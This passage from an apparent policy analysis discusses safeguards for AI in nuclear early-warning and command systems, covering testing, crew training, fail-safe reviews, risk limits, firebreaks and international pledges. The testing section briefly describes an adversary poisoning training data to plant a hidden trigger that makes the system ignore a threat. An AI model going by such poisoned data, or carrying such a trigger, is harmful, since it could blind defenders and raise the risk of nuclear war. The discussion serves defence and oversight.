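Separate models for the infrared and radar sensors matter because one shared fault can defeat both. Separating them means using different training data, different computers and preferably different contractors, and forbidding either model's output from changing the other's threshold.

Testers can look for shared faults by giving both models the same difficult but harmless events and counting how often both fail. If each model fails on one event in 100 and their errors are independent, both should fail on about one event in 10,000. Ten joint failures in 10,000 events would suggest a common cause.

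The main objection is that a single model that processes both kinds of data may detect faint attacks better. In its recent call for fusion tools, the Pentagon favours fast, combined displays. But it also asks for a record of where each alert's data came from, which would at least help crews notice when two reports share a source.

### Scoring the time that leaders gain

A score for warning software should count both detections and false alarms. Political leaders should set the weights, because the harm from a false alarm depends on launch policy. The score should also count the time that leaders gain. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) argues that AI in early warning could reduce risk by giving leaders longer to decide and de-escalate. Exercises could test this by measuring how many minutes a leader has left after hearing a usable assessment.

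The score should include the slowest cases, because software that speeds up only the easy alarms improves the average even though the most dangerous alarms still take as long as before.

A heavier penalty for false alarms would raise the detection threshold, so the system would miss slightly more attacks. By Turner's reasoning, those last few percentage points of detection add little deterrence, though a government that fears a stealthy first strike would probably disagree.

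### Letting the system report "unknown"

Software that must label every event as an attack or harmless has to guess about unfamiliar events. A third label, "unknown", would pass such events to people. Suppose the software mislabels 50 of 1,000 harmless events, an error rate of 5 percent. If it can label the 100 least certain cases "unknown", and those include 40 of the 50 mistakes, only 10 mistakes remain among the other 900 events, an error rate of about 1 percent.

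The ten remaining mistakes could be the most dangerous, because the software rates them as certain. Saltini and Pan (2024) warn in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that current AI can present false information confidently. In 1983 Petrov became more suspicious when his computer gave its warning the highest reliability rating, but he had spent weeks debugging the system. An officer who knew it less well might have trusted the rating.

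An enemy could also use jamming or odd trajectories to cause an "unknown" result deliberately, so procedures must specify what crews do next. NORAD was once prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor in a crisis as a sign of attack. Under a similar rule, an "unknown" result would raise alarm, which is the opposite of its purpose.

### Testing on rare and manipulated inputs

Ordinary tests use the data engineers expect, so warning software also needs tests with jammed, forged and missing data, on equipment with no connection to the live system. A harder problem, described in *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, is that an adversary could poison the training data so that the system ignores a particular threat. The tampering might go unnoticed until a crisis.

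Random testing is very unlikely to find a rare hidden trigger. If the trigger appears in one input in a million, 3,000 random tests have a 0.3 percent chance of including it. Inspectors would also have to check where the training data came from and who could have changed it.

Su and colleagues suggest that governments set stricter standards for riskier uses, as the European Union's AI Act does for civilian systems. The main drawback for deterrence is delay. Saltini and Pan expect states that feel strategically disadvantaged to accept more risk for speed, so those states may be the least willing to wait. Testing also achieves little if the results are never used to train operators, as happened with the Patriot missile system before 2003.

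### Training crews to question the software

The Patriot losses and the West Point experiment both suggest that training matters, although the experiment could not show that training caused the cadets' advantage.

Crews who are only told to be sceptical may reject good corrections along with bad ones. It would be better to drill them on a mix of correct assessments, false attack warnings and false all-clears, and score them on telling these apart. Officers in a warning conference could also record their own judgement before hearing anyone else's, so that one officer's mistake is less likely to influence the others.

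The drills would take staff time, and crews who expect planted errors might doubt a real warning. That risk is tolerable for a state that can retaliate after an attack. Training can't fix a procedure that requires officers to act on a questionable display, as happened in June 1980, so officers also need the authority to stop a checklist.

### Independent fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent inspection of how nuclear and related systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for reviews that cover AI in every nuclear-armed country. The group, a Washington non-profit, thinks reviewers may no longer be able to assume, as they once could, that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains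 central and that engineers can adequately test new technology. It adds that developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI, so a review team would need both kinds of expert.

Reviews are best suited to faults that no single office is responsible for fixing. An outside panel might have helped NORAD get its separate test computer before the false alarm of November 1979, though that is a guess. The Army's Patriot tests are a similar case, because testers treated soldiers' performance as separate from the system's.

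Su and colleagues mention a 2022 American fail-safe review as an example to build on. A review of an AI system could soon be out of date. If a panel reports every five years and engineers update the software every month, the panel sees one version in sixty. The panel would need the power to demand a new check whenever a model, its training data or its role changed.

A government can hold a review without a rival's consent and keep the findings secret, so a review does little to weaken deterrence. But secret findings don't reassure the rival, and officials can ignore them without public embarrassment. Overconfidence may be a bigger obstacle than open opposition. The Nuclear Threat Initiative writes that nuclear-armed states have historically trusted their own safety procedures, despite numerous close calls.

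### A maximum probability of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan propose that states agree on a limit for the probability of an accidental nuclear launch, such as 1 in 10 million a year. They borrow the idea from civil nuclear power, where by 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark that a reactor's chance of an accident with a large release of radioactive material should be below 1 in 1 million a year. This kind of regulation sets the required result and lets engineers choose how to achieve it, so a limit for nuclear command would apply to any mixture of people, old computers and AI.

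Analysts would compare a design with the limit by drawing an event tree, which follows an initial fault through each check that might stop it. In Saltini and Pan's example, an AI system invents threat data. Backup systems may correct the error, or operators may catch it by checking the source data. If both fail, the false data reach the people who draft strike recommendations. Analysts would then multiply the probabilities of failure along each path and add the results for every possible initial fault. If the total is above the limit, the state must take AI out of a risky task or strengthen a check.

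The Soviet Union had a similar target. Podvig reports that the designers of its command system wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. He cites his 2002 interview with Gennady Khromov about the history of Soviet strategic forces.

The asteroid criterion could mean anything from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 100 million a year, because asteroids a kilometre wide strike the Earth roughly every half a million years and ones like the dinosaur killer roughly every hundred million. It also concerned unauthorised launch, which designers can make physically difficult by requiring codes and several people. Codes can't prevent an accidental launch that the legitimate leaders order because they believe a false warning. The criterion is therefore a precedent for setting an extremely low target, but not for showing that a state has met one against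 false warnings.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the annual accident rate is below Saltini and Pan's number, 1 in 10 million, would take 30 million years without an accident. Testing each check separately is more practical. Suppose one dangerous error occurs each year and must get past three checks to cause an accident. If the checks fail independently, each can fail about once in 215 times and still meet the target. About 640 trials without a failure would show, with the same confidence, that a check is that reliable.

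But suppose also that in 1 percent of the first check's failures, the same cause disables the other two. The risk rises to about 1 in 21,500 a year, more than 460 times the limit, and testing each check separately 640 times would not reveal the shared cause. There is no usable data on the last step in the tree, whether leaders launch. In the more optimistic run of the model by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, even the bottom of the 90 percent range was 1 in 100,000 a year, a hundred times the proposed limit. A rival's risk estimate would be even harder to verify, because inspectors would need access to its command system.

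A state that adhered to the limit would also have to restrict launch on warning. The best detector in the earlier table gave one false alarm in about 170 years, and a state that launched on every alarm from that detector would exceed the limit by a factor of nearly 60,000. Governments that value prompt launch would therefore have a strong reason to reject the limit or to choose assumptions that make their systems appear to meet it.

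Saltini and Pan accept that the method handles human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think the attempt would still be useful because it would expose how little a promise of human control guarantees. An event tree can also show that one arrangement is riskier than another even when both totals are uncertain, which is a better use for it than certifying that a system is safe.

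### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". A leader who follows an AI recommendation still makes the decision, so this wording is narrower than Messmer's description of it as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions. The affirmation is also not a treaty, and Biden left office two months later.

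France, Britain and the United States had made a broader commitment to human control in a 2022 paper for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The commitment covers all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" should include warning and analysis, but Su and colleagues write that governments have yet to specify which actions must stay under human control.

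UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they will ensure it. The Assembly adopted the resolution, which is not legally binding, on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

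| State | Public position on human control | Vote on Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Human "in the loop" for informing and executing decisions; 2024 affirmation with China | Against |
| Britain | Human control for informing and executing decisions | Against |
| France | Human control for informing and executing decisions | Against |
| China | 2024 affirmation with the United States | Abstained |
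| Pakistan | Endorsed a 2024 summit document that supports human control | Abstained |
| Russia | No clear official position; its missile commander called replacing humans "currently impractical" | Against |
| India | No clear official position; retired officers favour human oversight | Abstained |
| Israel | No clear official position | Against |
| North Korea | No clear official position | Against |

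The positions in the table come from Su and colleagues' October 2025 survey. Counts that put seven states in favour of human control presumably include looser statements. The Russian commander's remark is a judgement about immature technology, so the answer could change later.

Several governments that support human control voted against the resolution or abstained. RSIS reports that Britain, France and the United States objected because the text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the resolution overlooked risks outside command systems and differences in how states manage their forces. The votes therefore show that these governments are reluctant to let other countries set the terms, not that they want machines to launch weapons.

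American support for UN work on military AI has also weakened. The United States backed a general resolution in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The American delegation said the 2025 text risked leading toward "centralized control over a critical technology".

Members of the US Congress introduced a bill in 2023 to ban federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system, but it did not become law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 does include a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. Neither measure would stop the armed forces from using AI to prepare the information the president uses to decide.

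Diplomatic talks in 2026 produced few rules. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes three days of informal talks in Geneva in June, the first UN gathering of its kind. *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (Perera, 2026) reports that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference failed in May. In November, talks on autonomous weapons ended with a watered-down agreement after opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

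On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for humans to keep control of these weapons, but the nuclear powers did not attend the meeting (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, 2026). *Latin America's Long Game* (Anduiza, 2026) reports that Latin American states want to go further and keep AI out of nuclear command altogether. Excluding AI would prevent faults in AI warning, but it would also give up the faster checking that might help leaders wait. As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement requires human control over nuclear launch decisions.

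### Why a person in the loop may control little

The Arms Control Association calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have no agreed definitions, rules or ways to hold one another accountable. Even a government that fully honored the principle could leave the human in the loop with very little to do.

In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at targets including an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, cited by Su and colleagues, said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. In that time, a person could hardly have done more than accept or reject what a screen displayed.

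Having several minutes to decide may help leaders little if they see only processed conclusions. Software may already have discarded some tracks, emphasised certain intelligence reports and selected which responses to list. A president can refuse every listed option but can't easily ask about evidence that was left out. Pressure also makes people rely more on advice, as the harder rounds of the aircraft experiments suggested.

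American rules leave a further gap. They require a human in the loop for nuclear decisions but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional weapons. Because some radars serve both nuclear and conventional missions, software approved under the looser standard could influence a nuclear assessment. The use of AI is also spreading at US Strategic Command. In March 2026 its head said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

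Defenders of the pledge can reply that it still rules out the worst designs, especially a machine with authority to fire on warning of an attack. This restriction matters because Soviet planners once discussed a fully automatic mode, and some American writers now want an American "dead hand" system.

The restriction may also weaken deterrence, since automating the threat made British MPs more willing to back down in the Estonia survey. A state that promises to keep humans in control gives up whatever leverage such a threat would bring. For a country with survivable submarines, that loss is small compared with the benefit of removing a machine that could start a war by itself.

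Verifying a pledge of human control is harder. Saltini and Pan see no simple way to do it, since outsiders cannot inspect the software. Su and colleagues suggest starting with a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, such as the nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is reportedly developing. A vehicle is easier to observe than software, though its owner could claim it is conventionally armed.

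Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons have argued in private that promising human control could legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that this concern kept such a promise out of an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023.

### Firebreaks

In September 2026 Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, proposed technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading toward nuclear escalation. His proposal does not specify a design. One possible design would let AI software display assessments but give it no electronic path to raise alert levels, change target lists or transmit orders. A person would have to take each of those steps on separate equipment.

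Older systems provide some evidence for physical safeguards. Soviet forces in peacetime could not physically carry out a launch order until leaders sent the preliminary command. In 2020, the Iranian operator who shot down a Ukrainian airliner was restrained only by a rule.

A barrier can also fail during a real attack, so firebreaks strengthen the "never" side of nuclear command but somewhat weaken the "always" side. Planners who expect the first strike to hit command posts would worry about this. Su and colleagues mention a related idea, a shutdown mechanism for AI systems that behave dangerously. An enemy who found a way to trigger the mechanism could blind the defender, so it should disconnect only the AI and leave the plain warning channel running.

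Even when a firebreak stops software from acting, a false assessment can persuade a person to act, so the firebreak has to be combined with safeguards on what crews and leaders see.

### Launch notices, hotlines and rules of conduct

Governments can prevent some false alarms without software by announcing missile launches in advance. A 1988 agreement commits Washington and Moscow to give at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of their long-range missile launches. Warning software could also compare such notices with sensor data, which would help when a notice doesn't reach the crew, as happened with the Norwegian rocket.

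Launch notification hardly weakens deterrence. An attacker might try to disguise a strike as a notified test, but notice of one missile heading for an ocean test range would not explain ten heading for cities. The benefit is also limited. Of the five American threat assessment conferences between 1978 and 1980, only the one caused by Soviet training launches in March 1980 involved missiles that a notice could have explained.

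None of these measures does much about inadvertent escalation from conventional attacks. To reduce that risk, Su and colleagues suggest steps to prevent drone attacks on nuclear infrastructure, and rules of conduct modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Such rules would deny armed forces some useful conventional targets. Ukraine, which has struck Russian bombers and an early-warning radar, would have had a strong reason to refuse them.

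Su and colleagues also want governments to adapt their crisis hotlines, such as the one that has linked Moscow and Washington since 1963, to dangers from AI. A government could use a hotline to explain that its warning software had malfunctioned and that the alert visible to the other side was a mistake. It would have to be willing to discuss the fault openly, and Washington's reply to Brezhnev after the November 1979 false alarm suggests that this can be hard.
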